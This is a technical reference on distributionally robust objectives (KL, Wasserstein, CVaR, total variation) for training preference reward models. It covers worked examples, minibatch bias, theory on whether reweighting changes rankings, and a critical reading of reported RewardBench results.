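For equally likely comparisons, the KL divergence of the weights is Σ qᵢ · log(N·qᵢ). The worst weights are exponential in the loss:

qᵢ is proportional to exp(lossᵢ / τ)

A larger radius gives a lower temperature τ. In the example, a temperature of 1 corresponds to a radius of about 0.85.

With the Bradley–Terry loss, exp(loss) is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, so at temperature 1 each comparison's weight is inversely proportional to that probability. The probability is 0.047 at margin −3 and 0.982 at margin 4, so the badly ranked comparison has about 21 times the weight of the easiest one.

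The weights are very sensitive to the temperature. The worst comparison has a weight of 0.31 at temperature 2, 0.63 at temperature 1 and 0.96 at temperature 0.5. No comparison's weight falls to exactly zero, but at low temperatures most comparisons have very little weight.

The worst-case loss also has a form that doesn't mention the weights, which Kuhn and colleagues derive:

min over τ of [ τ·ρ + τ · log( mean of exp(loss / τ) ) ]

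For the example, this is 0.85 + 1.21 = 2.06. A researcher can search for the τ that gives a chosen radius, or fix τ directly. With a fixed τ, the radius changes during training, because the weights become more equal as the losses do.

Like a χ² set, a KL set contains only reweightings of the comparisons already collected. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises both because neither contains a distribution that gives probability to unobserved data. If 2 per cent of a dataset's prompts are about mathematics, a large enough set includes a distribution in which 20 per cent are, but no KL or χ² radius makes the objective account for mathematics prompts if the dataset has none.

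Reweighting whole comparisons also changes the distribution of prompts, answers and labels together. Giving more weight to a badly ranked comparison can represent more prompts of that kind, more answers in that style, or more annotators with that preference. When similar comparisons have opposite labels, reweighting can change which preference is in the majority, although it cannot reverse the label on any one comparison.

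### Wasserstein sets

The radius of a Wasserstein set limits the average distance that data points move, so a new comparison can enter the set if it is close enough to an observed one. Kuhn and colleagues describe the Wasserstein distance as the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far.

Suppose the distance is the change in a comparison's margin, and the radius is 0.2. Lowering the margin of the worst comparison from −3 to −5 moves a tenth of the data by 2, which uses up the whole radius and raises the mean loss from 0.549 to 0.745. The mean loss can't exceed 0.749, because the Bradley–Terry loss never increases by more than 1 for each unit of lost margin. This is an instance of a theorem in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), which says that for a convex loss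 on an unbounded space of data, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss.

For a real reward model, the distance would have to apply to prompts and answers, for example through numerical vectors that describe them. If the score is a weighted sum of the entries in these vectors, the steepest slope is the length of the weight vector, and the robust objective is the average loss plus a penalty of ρ times that length. No comparison counts for more than it already did in the average loss. The penalty discourages large weights, which would let small changes in an answer alter its score a lot.

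Neural networks have no such exact formula, so methods for them approximate it. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) train policies with three kinds of set. They penalise the size of a gradient for Wasserstein sets, reweight the data for KL sets, and solve for one extra number for χ² sets.

A Wasserstein set represents shifts such as rewording or a gradual change in answer style. Whether it includes the shift that matters depends on the distance used to define it. For example, two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close in a vector space even though annotators would judge them very differently.

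### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the comparisons. It comes from finance, where it measures a portfolio's worst losses. For α = 0.2, CVaR is the mean loss of the worst two of the ten comparisons, (3.049 + 0.974) / 2 = 2.01. If α·N is not a whole number, the comparison at the boundary counts partially. For α = 0.25, the two worst comparisons have weights of 0.4 each and the third-worst has a weight of 0.2, so CVaR is 1.70.

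Sorting the losses is one way to compute CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev found another, which *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) restates and which reads as follows in terms of the tail fraction:

CVaR = min over t of [ t + E[(loss − t)₊] / α ]

Here E is the average over comparisons, and (loss − t)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. The t that minimises the expression separates the tail from the other losses. In the example, the expression is 2.75 at t = 0, 2.01 for every t between 0.474 and 0.974, and 2.52 at t = 2. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by the same amount multiplied by the share of losses above t and divided by α. The two changes cancel when the share above t equals α.

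#### CVaR as a cap on the weights

CVaR is also a distributionally robust objective. Its ambiguity set contains all weightings in which no comparison has more than 1/α times its original weight, so each weight is capped at 1/(αN). In the example, the cap is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The worst weighting assigns the maximum weight to the comparison with the highest loss, then to the next highest, until the weights sum to 1. It therefore weights all comparisons in the worst fraction α equally.

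The formula with t follows from the cap in a few steps. For any weights that respect the cap, and any t:

Σ qᵢ · lossᵢ = t + Σ qᵢ · (lossᵢ − t) ≤ t + Σ qᵢ · (lossᵢ − t)₊ ≤ t + (1/(αN)) · Σ (lossᵢ − t)₊

The equality holds because the weights sum to 1. The first inequality comes from replacing negative terms with zero, and the second from replacing each weight with its maximum. Every t therefore gives an upper bound on the worst weighted loss. When t is the loss at which the tail begins, both inequalities become equalities, because all comparisons with losses above t have the maximum weight and all those with losses below it have none.

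Because of this cap, the CVaR is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the training comparisons. Putting all the weight on such a group multiplies its members' weights by at most 1/α, which the cap allows. In the example, no group of two or more comparisons has an average loss above 2.01, whoever its annotators are and whatever its prompts are about. Group DRO requires someone to name the groups in advance, whereas CVaR covers every group that is large enough, including the unrealistic one made up of exactly the model's worst errors.

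#### The range of α and two conventions

As α falls from 1 towards 0, CVaR moves from the mean loss to the highest loss. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses this range to train classifiers that are less cautious than fully worst-case ones. It reverses the scale, so level 0 is the mean and level 1 is the maximum. Many sources do the same, and their "CVaR at 0.95" means the mean of the worst 5 per cent of losses. A reader who took 0.95 as the tail fraction α would expect an objective barely different from the average.

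Papers also differ in the quantity to which they apply CVaR. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a policy's returns rather than a reward model's training losses.

### Total variation as a mixture of CVaR and the maximum

The total variation objective has an exact expression in terms of CVaR:

worst-case loss = (1 − ρ) · (mean of the worst 1 − ρ of the losses) + ρ · (highest loss)

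In the example, the worst eight losses have a mean of 0.678, so the result is 0.8 × 0.678 + 0.2 × 3.049 = 0.543 + 0.610 = 1.15, the same as before.

Kuhn and colleagues prove the formula by solving the maximisation and its dual. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives a proof that shows where the two terms come from. Any distribution within ρ of the training data consists of a part of size 1 − ρ shared with that data and a part of size ρ that can be anything. The shared part is what remains after removing a fraction ρ of the training data, so its average loss is highest when the removed comparisons are those with the lowest loss, which gives the first term. The average loss of the other part can't exceed the highest loss, which gives the second term. Combining the worst choice for each part produces a distribution in the set, so the bound is exact.

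The formula shows that a small ρ is a mild setting, whereas a small α is a severe one. At ρ = 0.2, total variation gives no weight to the easiest 20 per cent of comparisons, keeps the usual weight on the others and adds a weight of 0.2 to the single worst. At α = 0.2, CVaR gives no weight to the easiest 80 per cent. However, even a mild total variation objective gives a fixed share of the weight to one comparison, regardless of the size of the dataset. In a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, CVaR at α = 0.2 divides the weight among the worst 10,000, while total variation at ρ = 0.2 gives a fifth of it to the worst one.

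### Training on minibatches

Finding the exact worst weights requires the loss of every comparison in the dataset at every step, which is impractical for a large language model. Levy and colleagues analyse a method that works on small random batches instead. Mandal and colleagues use the same method to train reward models:

1. Draw a batch of n comparisons and compute their margins and losses.
2. Find the weights in the ambiguity set that give the highest weighted loss within this batch.
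3. Multiply the gradient of each comparison's loss by its weight and add up the results.
4. Change the parameters by a small step against this combined gradient.

The second step takes little computation, not much more than sorting n numbers for the sets that Levy and colleagues study. The third step treats the weights as constants, although they depend on the model. This is valid because the weights already maximise the loss, so a small change in them would not change the loss to first order.

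A comparison's influence on training depends on both its weight and the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss at its margin, which is 0.95 at margin −3 and 0.02 at margin 4. Multiplying weight by slope gives the pressure to increase each margin. With the settings in the table, the worst of the ten comparisons accounts for 34 per cent of the total pressure under average-loss training, 60 per cent under CVaR, 61 per cent under total variation, 67 per cent under χ² and 86 per cent under KL. Total variation and CVaR are almost equal, although they give the worst comparison weights of 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, because CVaR puts the other half of its weight on the comparison with margin −0.5, where the slope is also steep.

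Mandal and colleagues prove that the method converges for a linear reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and the loss is convex. For this model, the theory supports averaging the parameters from all steps. For other reward models, including neural networks, they keep the best model found during training. The proof doesn't cover these models, so the evidence that the method works for them comes from experiments.

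Another way to minimise CVaR is to learn t along with the reward model. With t as a parameter, the objective in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is an ordinary average over comparisons. Training ignores comparisons with a loss below t and multiplies the gradients of the others by 1/α. This avoids the bias described below but makes the gradients noisy. At α = 0.05, about one comparison in twenty has any effect, and its gradient is multiplied by 20. In the analysis of Levy and colleagues, the number of gradient computations this approach needs grows with 1/α², compared with 1/α for their best method.

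### The bias of a finite batch

The batch method minimises an objective slightly different from the one it starts with. A batch may not contain the worst comparisons in the dataset, and the worst-case weights within a batch cover only the comparisons in it. The robust loss averaged over all possible batches is therefore at most the robust loss of the full dataset.

The ten comparisons show how large the difference can be. The full CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.01. If each batch is drawn at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, the average CVaR within a batch is as follows:

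| Batch size | Average CVaR within the batch | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.63 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1.89 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 1.95 | 0.06 |

With batches of five, CVaR at α = 0.2 is the loss of the single worst comparison in the batch. The comparison with margin −3 is missing from 59 per cent of batches, and in those an easier comparison gets the full weight. The average weight of the margin −3 comparison is therefore 0.41 instead of 0.5. The comparison with margin −0.5 gets 0.26 instead of 0.5, and the one with margin 0.5, which should get none, gets 0.16. Small batches replace the sharp boundary of the tail with a gradual one, so training minimises a milder objective than CVaR at the chosen α.

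Levy and colleagues bound the shortfall for losses between 0 and B. Up to constant factors, they find that it is at most

- B / √(αn) for CVaR, and never more than B
- B · √( (1 + ρ) · log n / n ) for χ² sets

For CVaR, the important quantity is αn, the number of comparisons from the tail in a typical batch of n. With a batch of 128, this is about 26 at α = 0.2 but only about one at α = 0.01. Once αn falls below 1, reducing α further changes nothing, because the worst comparison in the batch already has all the weight. The bound on the variance of the CVaR gradient is proportional to 1/(αn), so the gradient can be noisier when αn is small.

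Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images of digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error from using batches was negligible even at a batch size of 10, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times less computation than using the full dataset at every step. They also tested an estimator that removes nearly all of the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, but it worked less well because its gradients were noisier. These results are encouraging, although a classifier with a convex loss is much easier to train than a reward model built on a language model.

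Total variation is a harder case, because its objective includes the highest loss in the dataset. Mandal and colleagues state that the shortfall is at most proportional to √(log n / n), as for χ² sets, but this can't be true of every dataset. Suppose one comparison in a million has a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. At ρ = 0.2, the full objective is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08. Even a batch of 10,000 misses the high-loss comparison 99 per cent of the time, so the batch objective averages about 0.11. The bound for CVaR suggests the same problem, because CVaR approaches the highest loss as α approaches 0, and in that limit the bound no longer shrinks with n.

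For total variation, the batch size therefore also affects robustness, and two experiments with the same ρ but different batch sizes can minimise quite different objectives. With batches of 64, the additional weight goes to the worst comparison in each batch, so it is spread over roughly the hardest few per cent of the dataset. Larger batches concentrate it on fewer and more extreme comparisons.

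## Can reweighting the loss change which answer ranks first, or only how confident the model is?

A robust objective's guarantee covers the loss, but most users of a reward model care about which answer it ranks first. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that reweighting improves the ranking. Robust training mostly makes a sufficiently flexible model less confident, and at strong settings the model no longer ranks the answers. The exceptions involve limited-capacity models and more structured ambiguity sets.

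### The worst-case error rate

Count a misranked comparison as a loss of 1 and a correctly ranked one as 0, so that the average loss is the error rate e. Total variation then moves a weight of ρ from correctly ranked comparisons to misranked ones, and CVaR multiplies the weight of each misranked one by up to 1/α. The worst-case error rates are therefore

- min(1, e + ρ) for total variation
- min(1, e/α) for CVaR

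A model with no errors stays at zero, because reweighting the observed comparisons can't create an error.

| Error rate e | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | χ², ρ = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1 |

Each column either ranks the three models in the same order as ordinary accuracy or fails to separate them. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that this holds for every ambiguity set based on an f-divergence, a family of distances that includes total variation, χ² and KL. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give a short proof for CVaR. Every error has the same loss, so the worst-case error rate depends on the number of errors, not on which comparisons they affect.

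As Hu and colleagues point out, a researcher who chooses settings by the worst-case error rate on validation data will therefore end up with the model that has the lowest ordinary error rate. If α is small enough, the worst-case error rate can't distinguish between models at all. The reward models in Hong and colleagues' experiment misranked between 14 and 25 per cent of comparisons, so at α = 0.1 all of them would have a worst-case error rate of 1.

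The argument applies only to the worst reweighting. Two reward models with the same error rate can still differ in accuracy under a particular shift, such as a larger share of mathematics prompts, and robust training may happen to produce the better one.

### Smooth losses

Training minimises the logistic loss, which grows with the size of an error, so the result for error rates doesn't apply directly. Hu and colleagues prove two more theorems about smooth losses.

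The first theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. If the function f that defines the divergence is differentiable, robust training and average-loss training both favour the answer that most annotators prefer. The theorem does not cover total variation, because its f has a kink.

The second result covers finite data and any model trained with gradients, including neural networks. Average-loss training with a steeper loss can settle anywhere that robust training can. The steeper loss multiplies the slope of the original loss by a factor that never decreases as the loss grows. For the KL objective at temperature 1, this factor is exp(loss), or 1 + exp(−margin), and multiplying it by the slope of the logistic loss gives exp(−margin). The KL objective therefore amounts to average-loss training with the exponential loss, exp(−margin). At margin 4, the slope is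 0.018 under both losses, but at margin −3 it is 0.95 under the logistic loss and 20 under the exponential loss.

Under a mild condition, a steeper loss still favours the majority's answer. Hu and colleagues conclude that a steeper loss does more harm than good in classification, because it makes training more sensitive to outliers without changing the classifier that training aims for.

### Limited capacity

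When a model can't represent every preference, reweighting can change which comparisons it fits. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its length and correctness, and the squares of the two weights can add up to at most 1. In nine out of ten training comparisons, the preferred answer is one unit longer and equally correct. In the rest, it is one unit shorter but one unit more correct.

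| Training | Weight of length | Weight of correctness | Margin, common kind | Margin, rare kind | Mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.94 | −0.62 | 0.40 | 90% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 100% |

Average-loss training puts most of the model's limited weight on length and misranks the rare kind. CVaR raises the rare kind's share of the loss weight from 0.1 to 0.4, which is enough for the model to rank both kinds correctly. The mean loss rises because the model becomes less confident about the common kind, with its implied probability falling from 0.72 to 0.61. So with a smooth loss and limited capacity, reweighting can change which answer ranks first, and can even improve accuracy in distribution.

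That doesn't mean this happens often. Hu and colleagues used a KL set to test linear classifiers, which have little capacity, on eight datasets. When the shift of interest was a change in class proportions, robust training over single examples gave a higher average error rate than average-loss training on all eight, though on one the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. On the MNIST digits, for example, the error rate rose from 10.0 to 11.5 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may be the reason.

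### Groups and random choices

More structured uncertainty sets avoid the problem with the error rate. If weight can move only between whole groups of comparisons, a group's correctly ranked comparisons gain weight along with its misranked ones, so the result depends on which groups contain the errors. Suppose one reward model has an error rate of 22 per cent on all prompts, and another has 10 per cent on everyday prompts and 60 per cent on technical ones. If a fifth of the prompts are technical, the second model has the lower average error rate, at 20 per cent, but its error rate in the worst group is almost three times the first model's.

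Hu and colleagues therefore propose robustness over groups that the user specifies. On a letter-recognition dataset with two classes as the groups, this lowered the error rate under the worst-case class proportions from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent, but raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent. Robustness over single examples lowered the worst-case rate only to 34.7 per cent.

The CVaR result also doesn't cover models that choose their answers at random, because it assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same question. Zhai and colleagues consider five classifiers, each 90 per cent accurate, where at least four of the five are right on every example. A system that picks one of them at random for each example is still 90 per cent accurate on average, but no example has more than a 20 per cent chance of an error. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of its error rate is 0.2, compared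 with 1 for a single classifier of the same accuracy. But a majority vote of the five would be right every time, so random choice isn't the best way to use them. The benefit in this example comes from having several models that make different mistakes.

### One kind of comparison with 80 per cent agreement

The theorem about flexible models doesn't cover total variation or CVaR, but a simple case shows their effect. The calculation below is original to this reference, though Jian and Yang have published a related result.

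Suppose every comparison is between a short answer and a long one, and 80 per cent of people prefer the short answer. The model can't distinguish between individual comparisons, so it assigns the short answer the same probability p in all of them. Average-loss training sets p to 0.8.

Under a robust objective, any p above one half gives the minority's labels a higher loss, so the worst weighting increases their share as far as the set allows. Total variation raises it from 0.2 to 0.2 + ρ, and CVaR raises it to 0.2/α. The best p matches the new shares:

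- p = 0.8 − ρ for total variation
- p = 1 − 0.2/α for CVaR

When the set allows the minority's share to reach one half, the best p is exactly one half. Both labels then have a loss of 0.69, so reweighting them does not change the average loss. Any other p would lower the loss for one label but raise it by more for the other, and the worst weighting would emphasise the label with the higher loss.

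| Objective | Implied probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.3 or more | 0.50 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 or less | 0.50 | 0 |

The short answer ranks first until the implied probability reaches one half, where the model has no preference, but the ranking never reverses. In practice, the ranking becomes unreliable before that point, because noise in a finite dataset can flip the sign of a margin of 0.1.

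Under a KL objective with a fixed temperature τ, the best margin is τ/(1 + τ) times the average-loss margin, so it is half as large at temperature 1 and never reaches zero. If the radius is fixed instead, the margin reaches zero at a radius of about 0.22, and the answers tie. The function f that defines the KL divergence is differentiable, so Hu and colleagues' theorem about flexible models needs an exception for such ties.

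Jian and Yang study an uncertainty set in which each pair's label may flip with probability up to ρ. When the original labels are unanimous, they find that the best margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ) for ρ below 0.5 and zero from there on. This agrees with the total variation formula when 100 per cent of people prefer one answer, since p is then 1 − ρ. They see the smaller margin as protection against overconfidence. But in the 80 per cent example, the average-loss model is already perfectly calibrated, and every robust setting makes it underconfident. A real network that starts out overconfident could still benefit.

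### Several kinds of comparison together

Real data contain many kinds of comparison, and a single radius or tail applies to all of them. Suppose half the comparisons are clear, with 95 per cent of people agreeing, and half are contested, with 60 per cent agreeing. The model can set the margin for each kind freely. The table gives the best probabilities for each kind alone and for the two mixed.

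| Objective | Clear, alone | Contested, alone | Clear, mixed | Contested, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
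| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the reweighting is mild, the model's probability for the contested kind stays at 0.60, while its confidence on the clear kind falls. This happens because the few people who disagree with a confident prediction produce the highest losses, so their answers get the extra weight first. Both objectives in effect cap confidence at a single level. Kinds with agreement above the cap drop to it, and the rest stay where average-loss training would put them.

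The ceiling reaches one half when the minority labels in the whole dataset can gain half the weight. If m is their overall share, this happens at α = 2m for CVaR and at ρ = 0.5 − m for total variation. Here m is 22.5 per cent, so the model loses every ranking when α is 0.45 or lower, or when ρ is 0.275 or higher. If the dataset held only the clear kind of comparison, the model would keep its ranking until α fell to 0.1 or ρ rose to 0.45. Reweighting a dataset with many contested comparisons can therefore erase the model's preference even where nearly everyone agrees.

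A ceiling on the margins also affects policy training. It shrinks the largest margins most, so the policy has less to gain from choosing the better answer in the clearest cases. Shrinking all margins by the same factor would only act like a higher KL penalty β.

A real reward model can't set each margin independently, because its parameters affect many kinds at once. Putting more weight on one kind can therefore raise or lower the margins of others. The length and correctness example shows how this can correct a ranking, but it could equally make a correct ranking wrong.

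### When the model fits every training comparison

Large networks can often fit all their training data. Every loss is then close to zero, and so is any weighted average of the losses, which leaves no tail of high losses to reweight. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) observed this with group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their networks had almost no loss in any training group, and accuracy was low in some groups only on new data. Preventing a perfect fit, through stronger regularisation or early stopping, raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 points on three tasks.

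Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some models the weights have no effect on the final result. Their simplest case is a linear model with a squared loss and more features than training examples. Every gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the examples, so any weighting that brings the loss to zero ends at the same parameters. In their experiment on six images of digits, average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same model.

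With the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues prove that their direction converges to the one with the largest possible minimum margin, whatever the weights. When margins are large, the slope of the loss is close to exp(−margin), so multiplying a comparison's weight by 10 changes its gradient as much as lowering its margin by log 10, or about 2.3. That matters when margins are around 4 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds.

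One possible fix is a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. Weighting an example ten times as heavily then changes its margin by a constant factor, which still matters however large the margins become.

The proof for the logistic loss requires that no comparison's weight falls to zero, so it doesn't cover CVaR, which gives zero weight to every comparison outside the tail. Training with CVaR probably leads to the same limit. If the length of a linear model's parameter vector is fixed and then allowed to grow, the worst comparison comes to dominate CVaR too, so minimising CVaR also leads to the largest minimum margin.

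Zhai and colleagues also find that regularisation makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Their results for neural networks apply only to extremely wide ones, which behave almost like linear models, and with the logistic loss these results also require regularisation. All the results assume very long training.

In experiments with ordinary networks trained without regularisation, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reported that the effect of the weights diminishes over epochs, or passes through the training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, offer a theoretical explanation for models that can separate their training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) trained networks to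 tell cats from dogs, with extra weight on one of the two. In early epochs the share of test images labelled as dogs followed the weights, but the differences later shrank until networks with different weights largely agreed. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and a penalty on squared parameters each partly restore the effect.

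### Reward models trained for one or two epochs

These experiments ran for many epochs, but developers usually train reward models for only one or two. Mandal and colleagues trained theirs on 400,000 comparisons for two epochs. During the first epoch, each comparison is new to the model, so the model can't have memorised it. A model that ranks 80 per cent of new comparisons correctly will misrank about 26 in a batch of 128, which leaves plenty of errors for a robust objective to reweight.

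What happens in the second epoch is less clear, because reports differ on how quickly reward models memorise their data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes strong memorisation and a catastrophic collapse in performance when a reward model sees the same data again. Cohere therefore trained its reward model on about 4 million comparisons for a single epoch, before a second stage with a much smaller batch size. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) found that ordinary reward models begin to overfit after one or two epochs. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by contrast, training usually stopped after one or two epochs, but accuracy on held-out comparisons had not fallen much even after five.

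Overfitting doesn't prove that the training losses have vanished, since a model can become less accurate on new comparisons well before it fits every old one. A more direct test would be to record the loss on each comparison during the second epoch and count how many are still large enough to affect the weights.

In the first epoch, every comparison is new to the model, which can only use what it has learned from similar ones, so disagreement between annotators keeps some losses high. The calculations with 80 per cent agreement are therefore probably a better guide to this epoch than the theory of a perfect fit. With enough repetition, a large network can fit the label of each comparison separately, as if annotators had been unanimous, and then the loss weights stop mattering. The reward models of Mandal and colleagues had apparently not reached that point after two epochs, since their accuracy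 still depended strongly on ρ and fell sharply at 0.4.

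## What happened when reward models were trained with a robust loss?

Mandal and colleagues ran the most detailed test, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Robust training with a small radius hardly changed average accuracy, and training with a larger radius often failed. Accuracy on reasoning tasks improved, but most of that gain came from one set of mathematics comparisons and may reflect a change in which writing style the model prefers. These results are less favourable than the paper's abstract, which reports that robust training makes reward models more accurate on average, and markedly more accurate on some tasks, such as reasoning.

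### The experiment

Mandal and colleagues turned two chat models, Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, into reward models. They trained each on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. Training lasted two epochs and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network fixed. Each Gemma reward model took about six hours to train on eight GPUs.

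The robust runs used the minibatch method described earlier, mostly with total variation. The learning rate and other settings came from earlier work on reward models and were not tuned further, so they gave the robust runs no unfair advantage over average-loss training. But the paper used no separate validation set to choose the radius ρ, and compared radii directly on the test sets.

Each GPU processed batches of 16 comparisons. If it solves for its own weights, every comparison starts at 1/16, or 0.0625, and a larger ρ changes the weights as follows:

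| ρ | Weight of the hardest comparison | Relative to equal weighting | Comparisons with no weight | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.6 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 4.2 | 3 | 8.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 7.4 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 10.6 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 13.8 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 1 |

The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would produce an equally noisy gradient. At ρ = 0.4, almost half the weight on each GPU goes to one comparison. Averaging over the eight GPUs spreads that weight over eight comparisons per update. If the solver treated all 128 comparisons as one batch, the hardest would have a weight of 0.21 at ρ = 0.2, which is 27 times an equal share.

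### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 in the paper is the convergence result for linear reward models mentioned earlier. It assumes that the feature vector has length at most 1, that the weight vector has length at most F, and that people's true preferences follow a model of this kind. After T steps with batches of n comparisons, the proof bounds the gap between the expected robust loss and its lowest possible value by

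12F(1 + 2ρ) · √( (4 + log n) / n ) + 2/√T

up to constant factors in the second term. The first term is the bias from using batches, and the second is the usual error of stochastic gradient descent. To bring the gap down to ε, both T and n have to grow roughly with 1/ε². The number of comparisons processed therefore grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as many.

This bound is too loose to be informative about the experiment. For ρ = 0.2 and a batch of 128, the first term is 4.4F, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 4F given in the proof. Reducing the term to 0.1F would require a batch of about 480,000 comparisons, more than the whole training set.

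The proof also contains a mistake, which explains why the bias bound for total variation fails on the dataset with one rare, high-loss comparison discussed earlier. The root mean square of the worst-case weighting is always at least as large as its mean, but one step of the proof relies on the reverse. If a fifth of the weight moves to the hardest 0.01 per cent of the data, the root mean square is at least 20, but the proof gives an upper limit of 1.4. A χ² radius limits the root mean square directly, so the bound that Levy and colleagues derived for χ² sets doesn't have this problem.

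Mandal and colleagues point out that they need linearity only to show that training reaches the best possible parameters. For a neural network, they expect training to reach a point where small changes in the parameters no longer lower the robust loss. That argument relies on the same bias bound.

### Results on RewardBench

For Gemma, the paper reports means and standard errors over five training runs:

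| ρ | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average loss) | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 82.3 ± 4.1 | 33.6 ± 4.2 | 58.2 ± 5.6 | 50.5 ± 5.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 |
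| 0.8 | 75.4 ± 6.9 | 37.3 ± 4.0 | 56.5 ± 5.7 | 47.4 ± 7.7 | 54.1 ± 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best average, at ρ = 0.2, is 0.6 points above that of average-loss training. The standard error of that difference is also 0.6 points, and it doesn't account for the limited number of test comparisons or for picking the best of six radii on the test set. These runs are therefore compatible with no improvement.

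The average score changes little, but two categories change more. Reasoning rises by 4.6 points (standard error 2.4), and Chat-Hard falls by 2.5 points (standard error 0.7), so the drop on Chat-Hard is better established than the gain in reasoning. Many Chat-Hard comparisons pair a good answer with a worse one that looks attractive, and even the average-loss model does worse on them than random guessing. Emphasising the hardest comparisons in training did not improve results on Chat-Hard.

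Mistral's results, from one run per radius, show the same pattern on Chat-Hard. Its accuracy there falls from 61.4 per cent with average-loss training to 56.1 per cent at ρ = 0.2, and it loses 7 to 11 points on each of the four adversarial subsets. Its Reasoning accuracy falls from 71.5 to 66.0 per cent at ρ = 0.1 but reaches 74.6 per cent at ρ = 0.2. At every radius, its overall average is lower than with average-loss training.

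#### Single runs and repeated runs

The paper also contains a set of single Gemma runs, which tell a different story at large radii:

| ρ | Gemma, mean of five runs | Gemma, single run | Mistral, single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
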